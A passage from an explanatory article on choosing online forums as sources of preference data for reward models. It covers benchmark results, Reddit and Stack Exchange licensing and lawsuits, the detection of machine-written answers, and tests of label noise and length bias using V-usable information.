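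Votes also measure different things in different communities. On Quora, an answer's votes have depended partly on how many followers its author has. For Stack Exchange, the team counted the asker's acceptance as an extra upvote, which adds the opinion of the person who needed the answer. Nearly every Stack Exchange post is a question, while many Reddit posts are not.

The best evidence on whether objectivity matters comes from comparing sites within Stack Exchange, which share a voting system and a general style of moderation. If objectivity were the main reason for the platform's lead, the model trained on the mathematics site should have clearly beaten the one trained on a mix of other sites. It scored 2.7 points higher on RM-Bench, which includes a mathematics section, but 2.4 points lower on RewardBench, and the two were level on both PPE tests. These small differences are mild evidence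 that something about the platform mattered more than the subject, though the mixed group also contains plenty of objective questions.

To separate these causes, researchers would need pairs on the same subject from both platforms, such as r/askphysics and Stack Exchange's physics site, with equal numbers of pairs and answers of similar length. If the gap remained, the subject couldn't explain it. They could then compare two similarly moderated Stack Exchange sites, one about facts and one about personal experience. Until someone makes these comparisons, Wang and colleagues' results are a good reason to prefer Stack Exchange to an unselected sample of Reddit, but a weak reason to exclude a well-moderated forum for parents.

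### Forum votes compared with other labels

A developer also needs to know whether any forum is worth using when other labels are available. The WorldPM experiments allow a rough comparison because Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three other datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. UltraFeedback has GPT-4's scores for language models' answers, which the team turned into about 100,000 pairs. RLHFlow is a public collection of about 800,000 pairs. The figures for these three are averages calculated from the paper's separate results, without its correction for style.

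| Training data | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes (800,000) | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 62.1 | 62.8 | 70.5 | 81.1 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 60.9 | 63.1 | 72.4 | 82.8 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 65.5 | 67.4 | 72.2 | 86.0 |

The preference model trained on Stack Exchange votes has the best score on RMB and the second best on PPE-Human and RewardBench. But the one trained on HelpSteer2 comes close on three of the four benchmarks with less than 1% as many pairs. A careful annotator's comparison of two chatbot replies is evidently far more useful for training than a typical pair of forum answers. The training settings differed between datasets, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

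A developer can use both. Wang and colleagues trained models first on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and then on one of the other datasets, and compared them with models trained only on the other dataset. The next table shows the average gain from adding the Stack Exchange stage, in percentage points, across eight tests with correct answers. The gains are again calculated from the paper's results, this time with its correction for style.

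| Second-stage data | Gain, 7-billion-parameter model | Gain, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The forum stage helped most when there was little other data. With RLHFlow, the larger model gained less than a point on average and got slightly worse on some tests. Gains on PPE-Human were smaller, between 0.6 and 1.9 points, but they were all positive. So the votes had taught the models something useful for subjective judgements after all, even though more votes alone hadn't improved those scores. (The paper's own percentages look larger because they are relative: it reports a rise from 60.75 to 69.30 as 14.08%.)

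Starting the preference model on Stack Exchange votes also helped an assistant trained with it. The team trained QwQ-32B, a Qwen language model, by reinforcement learning with two versions of an in-house preference model, only one of which had started on those votes. With that version, the assistant's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal test of code and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. On AlpacaEval, it rose only from 90.9 to 91.0. The gain in creative writing is encouraging because the source is mostly technical, though outsiders can't repeat the internal tests. All these experiments started from Stack Exchange, so they don't show whether another community would have worked better or worse.

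Results for SHP are less flattering to forum votes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (the 2026 paper that used four SHP subreddits) trained assistants on the voters' choices and on labels from a much smaller model. The small model, with half a billion parameters, learned from 30% of the pairs and then labelled the rest. In the method that the paper proposes, each pair counts in proportion to the small model's confidence:

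C = 2 × (sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − 0.5)

The weight is 0.46 when the two rewards differ by 1 but only 0.10 when they differ by 0.2, so pairs with similar rewards have little influence on the assistant.

The paper used the smaller SteamSHP model, SteamSHP-Large, to compare each assistant's answers with those it gave before preference training. A result of 50% would mean no improvement. Assistants trained on the voters' own choices averaged 53.9%, those trained on the small model's labels 55.8%, and those trained with the confidence weights 56.6%. In r/askbaking, one of the assistants trained on votes scored 49.1%, slightly worse than before the training.

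Surprisingly, SteamSHP-Large, a judge trained on forum votes, preferred assistants that hadn't learned from those votes directly. The most likely reason is that the small model can reproduce only the predictable part of the votes, so its labels leave out some of the random variation. SteamSHP-Large has also learned only the predictable part and would favour answers that fit it. But that part reflects voters' biases as well as the quality of the answers. If both models had learned that voters like long answers, the assistants could have scored better just by writing more.

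The differences may also be too small to mean much. When the researchers repeated their main experiments on other datasets, the results typically varied by a few points from run to run. The assistants' starting points also differed, because each was first trained to imitate the answers its own labels marked as better.

The low scores for votes stand out more than the differences between methods. The paper's 14-billion-parameter assistants averaged 53.3% when trained on SHP's votes, compared with 78.8% on HH-RLHF's annotated pairs and 78.1% on UltraFeedback's pairs with the same method. A different preference model judged the results for those two datasets, so the gap doesn't measure label quality alone. SteamSHP-Large, which judged the SHP results, may be bad at detecting improvements in machine-written answers. People would have to compare the assistants' answers themselves to find out whether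 SHP's votes helped so little.

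## May the posts be used, and did people write them?

A community can meet all four of SHP's criteria and still be a poor source if researchers don't have permission to train on its posts or if chatbots wrote some of the answers. Permission depends mostly on the platform, since the same Reddit terms apply to r/askphysics and r/AskOuija. Whether people wrote the answers depends partly on the community but more on when the answers were posted.

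### Reddit's terms before and after 2023

The Stanford team scraped Reddit under the terms of use for its API, the interface through which programs fetch posts, and had no contact or written agreement with the company. Under those terms, users own what they write, and Reddit grants a licence to "copy and display" it, which doesn't clearly cover training a model. Reddit could also revoke the licence, and nobody could sublicense it, so people who download SHP don't receive Reddit's permission to use the posts.

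The team point out that Fan and colleagues had released ELI5 without a licence, that Anthropic had scraped Reddit for preference data, and that a service called Pushshift regularly published copies of the whole site. These precedents show that the practice was common, but not that it was lawful.

By July 2023, when the team updated the documentation for SHP-2, Reddit's terms explicitly prohibited using posts to train "a machine learning or artificial intelligence model" without the express permission of the rightsholders. The team said that they had followed an earlier version of the terms and that the legality of training depends on the country. The rightsholders are the users, so a thread with 50 comments could require permission from 51 people, and no research team could collect that for hundreds of thousands of pairs.

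Open copies of Reddit became unavailable at about the same time. Kumar and colleagues built ComPRed from posts that Pushshift's API had supplied in April 2023, which they took from Dolma, a large text collection. They call this the last licensed public Reddit dataset because the API is no longer supported. It isn't clear what "licensed" means, since the Stanford team believed that Pushshift's copies had no licence. Kumar and colleagues may mean Dolma's own licence, but compilers can license a collection without having the right to license the posts in it.

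Reddit now sells access to its data. In 2023 it announced charges for its API, and volunteer moderators went on strike for several days, according to La Nación's *El desafío de Reddit*. Google and OpenAI later agreed to pay a reported $60 million and $70 million a year to train on that data. These deals are uncertain. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* reports that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said in October 2026 that talks with both companies were continuing and might end without a deal.

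Huffman also plans to make people sign in to read most of the site, partly to curb scraping. The first trials are planned for the last quarter of 2026 in selected markets outside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit search traffic slumps, will push visitor sign-ins to curb AI scraping*. If signing in means accepting the user agreement, a scraper will find it harder to argue that the agreement doesn't apply.

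### The lawsuits over scraping

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of its user agreement, among other things. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims, which only a federal court could hear. A federal judge disagreed on 30 March 2026 and sent the case back to a California state court, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims* (2026). She reasoned that the user agreement restricts scraping for commercial use, and that this obligation goes beyond copyright law.

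In September, a San Francisco judge largely rejected Anthropic's attempt to end the suit, as Berg (2026) reported in *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*. Reddit can pursue its claims of breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition, and may amend two other claims. The National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) stresses that the ruling doesn't decide whether Anthropic is liable.

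In a second case, in New York, Reddit accuses Perplexity, an AI search company, of getting Reddit posts through firms that scrape them from Google's search results. According to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*, the judge dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition but let Reddit argue that the companies conspired to get round Google's technical protections, in breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In December 2026, a judge largely refused to release one of the scrapers, Oxylabs, from the suit (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*).

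Both cases are against companies, and a court might treat a university's non-commercial dataset differently. But researchers who have checked only copyright law should also read the user agreement, because a contract claim doesn't depend on who owns the posts. The New York case shows that getting posts through someone else doesn't prevent a lawsuit.

### Stack Exchange's open licence

Stack Exchange posts are easier to use because their writers publish them under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a text, even commercially, if they credit the writer and share adaptations on the same terms. SHP-2 includes the writers' usernames and links to their profiles, so they can be credited. It is less clear how these conditions apply to a preference model, which learns from thousands of writers and outputs a single number.

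The company has since made its data harder to get. In 2024, it moved its regular archive of posts behind a login and began asking downloaders to agree not to train large language models on it. It is open to dispute whether a site can attach such a condition to posts under CC BY-SA, and copies from before the change carry only the licence. Stack Overflow also signed a partnership with OpenAI that year, according to Futurism's *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow*, so it objects more to unpaid training than to training itself.

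### Consent and deleted posts

A licence doesn't show that the writers would have agreed to this use. Someone who described their symptoms in r/askdocs in 2019 wanted a doctor's opinion and almost certainly wasn't thinking about preference models. In the New York case, companies make a similar point against Reddit. Perplexity says that Reddit is suing on behalf of users who never consented, and a scraping company argues that the content belongs to those users (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims*). But even if users own the content, that doesn't help a scraper that hasn't asked for their permission either.

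Deleting a post is the clearest way for a user to withdraw it. The Stanford team left out posts and comments by deleted users, and Kumar and colleagues left out comments that their writers had deleted or changed. Both filters miss deletions made after the data was collected, so a comment that its writer deleted in May 2023 can still be in ComPRed and in every downloaded copy.

SHP records the ID of each post and comment, so its maintainers could look them up and drop those that have disappeared. They could instead publish only the IDs, so that each team fetches the text itself and gets only what still exists, but many researchers could not afford Reddit's charges. Neither method changes a preference model that was already trained on a deleted comment. Its developer would have to retrain it.

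The National Law Review reports that Reddit's interference claim in its lawsuit against Anthropic relied partly on a statement by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that it didn't know whether Reddit data from its training had been deleted. A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence of what its developer did. At this stage, though, the judge only had to decide whether Reddit's allegations were sufficient.

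Kumar and colleagues also discarded user identifiers, and argue that community-level preferences avoid the privacy concerns of individual feedback. The argument is convincing for voters, since a score doesn't reveal who they were. Writers are less protected, because anyone can search the web for a distinctive sentence from a post. Just over half of ComPRed's training pairs come from communities about gender and sexuality, where being identified could harm the writer.

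### Why the 2023 cut-off matters

The Stanford team describe SHP as human-written and include only posts from before 2023. They give no reason for the cut-off, but it is now one of the dataset's most useful features, because few forum members had a program that could write a passable answer before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The rule has a small gap because it applies to the date of the post, not the answers. SHP's documentation dates from 1 March 2023, so people had at most about three months to paste in a chatbot's answer. The gap is larger in SHP-2, which came out later and includes Stack Exchange, where questions can get new answers years afterwards. The time-order rule also makes these late answers more likely to appear as the preferred ones. Both datasets record when each answer appeared, so researchers can drop pairs that include an answer posted after November 2022.

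Machine-written answers could be useful if researchers knew which ones they were. Rosset and colleagues' votes-only model scored ChatGPT's answers inaccurately, and votes on such answers might have corrected this. Without labels identifying machine-written answers, their effect is unpredictable. If members downvote anything that sounds like a chatbot, the preference model may learn to penalize the style of the assistant it is meant to train. If they upvote polished but empty answers, it will learn to reward those.

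### How many answers did chatbots write?

Estimates of machine-written text on Reddit are low. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study that ran a trained detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that around 2.5% were machine-written. ChatGPT was released 11 months into that 31-month period. If the posts were spread evenly and all the machine-written ones came after the release, they would make up about 3.9% of posts from then on. The same study's estimate for articles on Quora and the blogging site Medium was roughly 40%, which is a good reason to avoid recent answers from Quora.

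Preference pairs depend more on comments than on posts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared changes in informational communities with changes in a control group of other communities. According to a detector called Fast-DetectGPT, machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in the informational communities relative to the controls, with a confidence interval for the decline of 0.7% to 11.2%. A second detector showed practically no difference.

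This result is encouraging for communities like SHP's, but it doesn't show how many comments are machine-written, because an equal rise in both groups would cancel out. GPT-4o was also the only language model whose comments Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect, so comments by other models may have gone undetected.

Stack Overflow bans machine-written answers, but people post them anyway. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) reports a significant increase in these answers and introduces a detector trained on sets of three answers: one by a person, one by ChatGPT and a reference answer. The detector outperformed general tools such as GPTZero, and moderators used its recommendations to find and remove suspected answers. Because the moderators acted on those recommendations and couldn't be certain who had written an answer, the removals aren't independent proof that the detector was right.

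All these estimates depend on how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, and that rate varies widely by detector and threshold. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports the rates on RAID, a benchmark for AI-text detectors. With the threshold at 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of human texts and another detector, Binoculars, flagged none. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 1.7%.

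Even a false-positive rate of 5%, which the paper uses to compare detectors, is too high for filtering forum comments. Suppose 2,500 of 100,000 comments are machine-written and the detector catches 80% of them. It correctly flags 2,000 comments and wrongly flags 4,875, so 71% of the comments it removes were written by people.

Detectors may also make more mistakes with some people's writing than with others'. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector from the GPT-2 era flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may in fact have been machine-written.

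Old posts offer a way to measure a detector's mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran detectors on web pages from 2019 to 2021, where the researchers could count every flag as a mistake. A team could do the same with a subreddit's old comments and then correct its estimate for the new ones:

machine-written share = (f − e) / (d − e)

Here f is the share of new comments that the detector flags, e is the share of old comments it flags, and d is the share of machine-written comments it catches. If f is 4%, e is 1.5% and d is 80%, the machine-written share is about 3.2%. The hardest value to measure is d, because the team would need sample answers from the chatbots that members use. The formula can't show which comments are machine-written, but it can help a team decide whether a community is worth using.

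### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Exchange, the platform with the best results in WorldPM, is producing very little new data, at least on its largest site. Stack Overflow gets fewer than 1,000 questions a month, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which took its counts from Stack Exchange's public database.

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
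|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall is probably steeper.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 47% from its peak when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots are not the only cause of the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) traces the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing questions faster, and notes that it sped up in June 2020. But the number of questions has fallen by 99% since ChatGPT came out.

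Stack Overflow's head of community replied that such reports "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge", as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). This is true of the archive, which still has its answers and votes. But 969 questions a month can't supply much new preference data, especially as most Stack Exchange posts get only one reply.

On Reddit, by contrast, people have kept asking for information, as the title of *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* states. New questions are therefore easiest to find on Reddit, although permission to use posts is harder to get there than on the other platforms.

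### Old posts or new ones?

How much a post's age matters depends on what a preference model should learn from it. Wang and colleagues' model learned to judge ordinary chat from votes on mathematics, and any general qualities it picked up, such as relevance, are unlikely to date quickly. Facts can date sooner, so a programming answer from 2015 may have won its votes with code that no longer runs, and an old answer in r/legaladvice may rest on a law that has changed. Old posts also contain no questions about recent software or events.

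For a general preference model, Stack Exchange answers from before December 2022 are the safest choice. They have an open licence, people almost certainly wrote them, and the platform did best in the WorldPM comparison. SHP's Reddit pairs are about as likely to be human-written, but the permission to use them is much weaker.

New posts are worth using mainly in subjects where good answers change quickly, such as software, tax and medical treatment. Teams that use them should prefer communities whose moderators remove chatbot answers, and should keep old and new pairs separate to test whether the new ones help. They could also pay annotators to compare current assistants' answers to current questions. Judging by HelpSteer2's results, a modest number of comparisons might be enough, and the annotators can consent to the use of their work.

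## How can a candidate community be tested before it is used?

A small team can learn most of what it needs to know about a forum before building a large dataset from it. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) noted that no existing efforts measured and compared preference datasets, and proposed comparing them by size, label noise and information content. The steps below mainly test for noise and information, starting with the check that takes the least effort so that the team can stop early if the forum fails. The order, sample sizes and cut-offs are proposals, not established standards.

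| Step | What the team does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the rules | Reads the rules and 200 posts | Few posts ask for anything, or the rules invite harmful advice |
| 2. Read pairs | Judges 50 random pairs by hand | The winners are mostly funnier, not more helpful |
| 3. Ask experts | Has two experts judge 100 pairs without seeing the scores | Experts side with the votes in fewer than 60 pairs |
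| 4. Train a pilot | Trains a small preference model on a few thousand pairs | Length predicts the votes almost as well as the whole text does |
| 5. Test elsewhere | Tries the pairs on other communities and on assistants' answers | Adding the pairs makes an existing preference model worse |

### Rules, pairs and experts

The first step applies the Stanford team's criteria. The second is a close reading of comments, a method taken from *Follow the Rules (or Not)*. The coders in that paper picked posts with large differences in score, but a team testing a forum should draw pairs at random, because most of its training data will be ordinary pairs. It should take one pair per post and read the comments before seeing which one won, because it is easy to find reasons to justify a known result.

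The third step needs people who know the subject. For *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), mostly computer science graduate students judged answers to questions from r/explainlikeimfive. They often didn't know the topic well enough to tell whether an answer was correct, and said experts would judge better.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. In one part of the study, the experts compared a highly upvoted Reddit answer with a less upvoted one. They preferred the highly upvoted answer 62.4% of the time, averaged over the fields. The figure ranged from 40% in technology to 80% in history, but the totals imply only ten pairs per field, except history, which had five. The technology result therefore reflects four choices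 out of ten by one person. Even the overall average has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing.

With 100 pairs the margin shrinks to about 10 points, so the table sets a minimum of 60 agreements. Hiding the scores stops the experts from following the crowd. Two experts should judge each pair, with a third to settle disagreements, because even Xu and colleagues' experts often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers concluded that a single overall judgement hides too much, so it helps to ask separately about accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding.

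Experts can also favor longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer matched their preferences in 68% of comparisons, which included some answers by GPT-3. A team should therefore check whether its experts still agree with the votes when the two answers are about equally long.

The experts in that study earned $3.25 per question and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each, so they made only $6.50 to $13 an hour. Collecting 200 judgements would cost $650 at $3.25 each, or $1,500 to $3,000 at $30 an hour.

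### V-usable information

A pilot model can check thousands of pairs for patterns, while experts can judge only a few. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) describes a way to measure how much a text helps a model predict its label. According to the Stanford documentation, SHP's creators used techniques from this paper, but the documentation doesn't explain how these affected the choice of subreddits.

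V stands for a family of models, such as all the models one could get by training the language model BERT on a new task. Encrypting a text doesn't remove the information it contains about its label, but a model that can't decrypt the text can no longer use that information. V-usable information counts only what the family can use. It is the drop in the family's uncertainty about the label, Y, once it sees the input, X:

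I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the lowest average of −log₂(probability of the true label) that a model in the family can reach without seeing the input. H(Y | X) is the lowest average that a model in the family can reach when it sees the input. Both are measured in bits.

Ethayarajh and colleagues took this definition from earlier work and added a version for a single example, called pointwise V-information, or PVI:

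PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g\[∅\](y) + log₂ g′\[x\](y)

Here g is a model trained on empty inputs, and g′ is a model of the same family trained on the real inputs. Each term uses the probability its model gives to the true label, y. A team estimates the V-usable information by training both models and averaging PVI over pairs that neither model trained on.

For a preference pair, the input is the question with both answers, and the label is the answer the voters preferred. If the answers are in random order, the labels are balanced. The best the model without input can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, so the baseline is 1 bit.

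| Probability given to the voters' choice | Calculation | PVI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 − 0.07 | 0.93 bits |
| 0.8 | 1 − 0.32 | 0.68 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 − 1.74 | −0.74 bits |
| 0.1 | 1 − 3.32 | −2.32 bits |

A model that gives the true label a probability of 0.8 scores 0.68 bits better than it would by ignoring the text and assigning 0.5. If it gives the true label only 0.3, it scores 0.74 bits worse than that baseline, so the pair is worth checking manually.

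A team that trains its pilot with the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't need a second model when the labels are balanced, because PVI is 1 − loss / 0.693. Dividing by 0.693 converts the loss from natural logarithms to bits.

Three of SHP's four creators later measured their dataset this way in *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024). Using T5-base, a small language model, they found 0.117 bits of usable information in SHP. For comparison, a model that always gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.7, and was right 70% of the time, would average 0.12 bits.

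### Is the label predictable for the wrong reason?

The team can also use this measurement to expose shortcuts by removing part of the input, retraining the model and seeing how much usable information is left.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This should be impossible without the first sentence, but BERT given only the second could still use about half as much information about the answer as it could with both.

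| Correct relation | Both sentences | Second sentence only | First sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 1.19 bits | 0.57 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Neither | 1.06 bits | 0.55 bits | −0.02 bits |
| Contradicts | 1.31 bits | 0.59 bits | −0.02 bits |

The clues came from how people wrote the second sentences. The word "nobody", for instance, was the strongest sign of a contradiction. A model could score well by learning such habits without learning to compare the sentences.

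Length is the obvious shortcut to test for in forum votes. Zhang and colleagues gave T5-base only the difference in length between the two answers. In a separate test, they repeated the shorter answer until the lengths matched, then gave the model both answers.

| Information given to T5-base | Usable information in SHP |
|---|---|
| Question and both answers | 0.117 bits |
| Difference in length only | 0.066 bits |
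| Answers made equally long | 0.031 bits |

In SHP, length alone provided 56% as much usable information as the full text. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, it provided only 0.037 bits, so length was a stronger clue to SHP's votes than to the HH-RLHF annotators' choices. The last row may be misleading, because repetition makes an answer look odd and could also reveal which answer was originally shorter.

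The researchers then applied an easily copied filter, removing SHP pairs in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other. This cut their training set from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. An assistant trained on the remaining pairs wrote answers averaging 57 words instead of 109, while its accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.11%.

Each candidate forum needs its own test because some shortcuts exist only in certain communities. Across SHP, the rarity of an answer's words gave T5-base 0.006 bits of information, below the 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues treat as negligible, but it gave more than 0.01 bits in r/askscience and r/askcarguys.

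A team can also train the pilot on the two answers without the question. The result is harder to interpret than in SNLI, because one answer may be clearer or more accurate whatever the exact question was. *What's In My Human Feedback?* found that adding the prompt to its numerical representations of answers didn't improve predictions of people's choices, and suggests that answers often reveal the important details of the prompt. A small drop in accuracy when the question is removed is therefore not enough to reject a forum.

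*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for preference models, uses a sharper test of whether a model's choices depend on the prompt. It takes several answers to one prompt and writes a new prompt to suit each answer, without naming the desired style. A model that ignores the prompt will choose the same answer every time. A team could do this with 50 pairs by rewriting each question to suit the less popular answer. For example, a request to explain why a cake sank could become a request for a quick way to rescue it before guests arrive. If the pilot's ranking rarely changes, it depends little on the question.

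### What a high or low value means

A high value shows that voters are consistent, not that they reward helpfulness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* estimated how different qualities affected an answer's chance of winning in SHP at equal length. Anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical guidance raised it by 10 percentage points, a definite answer without qualifications by 8, slang by 7 and a joke in place of advice by 3. The analysis left out questions with objectively correct answers, so these figures don't describe all of SHP. Still, a pilot model that learned to reward anecdotes over practical guidance would gain usable information while becoming a worse judge of advice.

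A low value is ambiguous too, because the votes may be close to random or the pairs may require knowledge that a small model lacks. Reading the pairs with the lowest PVI helps to distinguish these causes. Zhang and colleagues read the eight lowest-PVI pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and judged that three had the wrong label and three were ambiguous. In one pair, a user asked how to steal from a cash register at work, and the label favoured a reply that offered a complete guide.

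When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with a negative PVI from the harmlessness data, the trained assistant's accuracy at picking the preferred answer rose from 60.4% to 64.6%. Deleting the same number of pairs at random raised it only to 60.7%. On UltraFeedback, the gain from deleting negative-PVI pairs was less than half a point. With balanced labels, a negative PVI means only that the pilot disagreed with the voters. If the voters are experts and the pilot is a small model, deleting these pairs could remove the most useful ones.

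PVIs also depend on the model. Correlations between different models' PVIs were above 0.8 in SNLI, but between 0.4 and 0.65 in CoLA, a grammar dataset with less usable information. SHP has 0.117 bits of usable information, so PVIs for single forum pairs will probably be unreliable as well. A team should train the pilot at least twice from different random starting points and read only the pairs that score badly each time.

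Several precautions make the average more reliable:

- Keep all pairs from one post on the same side of the split between training and test data, as the Stanford team did.
- Stop training early. Usable information fell sharply in SNLI when models overfitted, while accuracy had barely declined.
- Repeat the pilot with half the pairs. If the value is still rising with more data, the pilot is too small for a low value to count against the forum.
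- Run the same pilot on an equal number of pairs from a community the team already trusts.

The method also assumes that training and test pairs come from the same distribution, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. The method therefore can't measure how well a pilot transfers to another forum, which requires a separate test.

### Other communities and assistants' answers

In the fifth step, the team first measures the pilot's accuracy on votes from two or three other forums, including at least one on a related subject. The Stanford team recommends reporting accuracy separately for different score ratios, because clear preferences are easier to predict. Without that breakdown, a forum with more one-sided votes would look like a better match.

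Tests on assistants' answers matter more if the preference model will train an assistant. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes RewardBench as the benchmark on which researchers compare general-purpose reward models. A pilot model trained only on a few thousand forum pairs will probably do badly on it, however good the forum is. Wang and colleagues in effect ran a much larger pilot when they compared platforms, using 800,000 pairs from each.

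For a fairer test, a small team can train two preference models, one on its existing data plus the candidate community's pairs, and the other on its existing data plus the same number of extra pairs from communities it already trusts. The second model is needed because extra data from any source might have improved the first.

### An invented example: a forum for carers

Suppose a charity runs a forum for people who look after an elderly relative. It has 60,000 members, which is below SHP's minimum, and most answers draw on members' own experience. The members have agreed to let their posts be used, and the team takes only threads that ended before December 2022.

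Under the forum's rules, people should say what they tried and what happened, and its moderators remove jokes. In 148 of 200 posts, the poster asks for something, and the rest are mostly updates. The team keeps the questions and reads 50 pairs of replies. The winner seems more helpful in 29 pairs, 12 are too close to call, and the loser seems more helpful in 9. In several of those 9, a kind reply beat a correct explanation of a benefit rule.

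Two experienced care advisers then judge 100 pairs, and a third settles their disagreements. The final judgments agree with the votes in 64 pairs. They agree in 48 of the 70 pairs (69%) for practical questions, about equipment or benefits, but in only 16 of the 30 pairs (53%) for requests for comfort, which is about what guessing would produce.

In the pilot, the whole text carries 0.10 bits of usable information and length alone carries 0.07, which would be a reason to stop. After the team drops pairs in which one answer is more than twice as long as the other, the figures fall to 0.06 and 0.01. The remaining pairs carry less signal, but most of it doesn't come from length.

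Finally, the team adds the practical pairs to its existing data and tests the model on 200 pairs of assistants' replies to carers' questions. The advisers have also judged these 200 pairs.

| Training data | Correct on carers' questions | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 122 of 200 | 84.0 |
| Plus pairs from trusted communities | 125 of 200 | 84.2 |
| Plus practical pairs from the carers' forum | 136 of 200 | 84.1 |

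The team decides to use the practical questions, with the length filter, and to leave out the requests for comfort. Some of the gain on carers' questions may be luck, but the forum's pairs did no harm elsewhere and cover a subject missing from the existing data. The case against the requests for comfort is weaker, because care advisers may not be the best judges of what comforts a carer. Before rejecting those pairs permanently, the team should ask some carers to judge them without seeing the scores.
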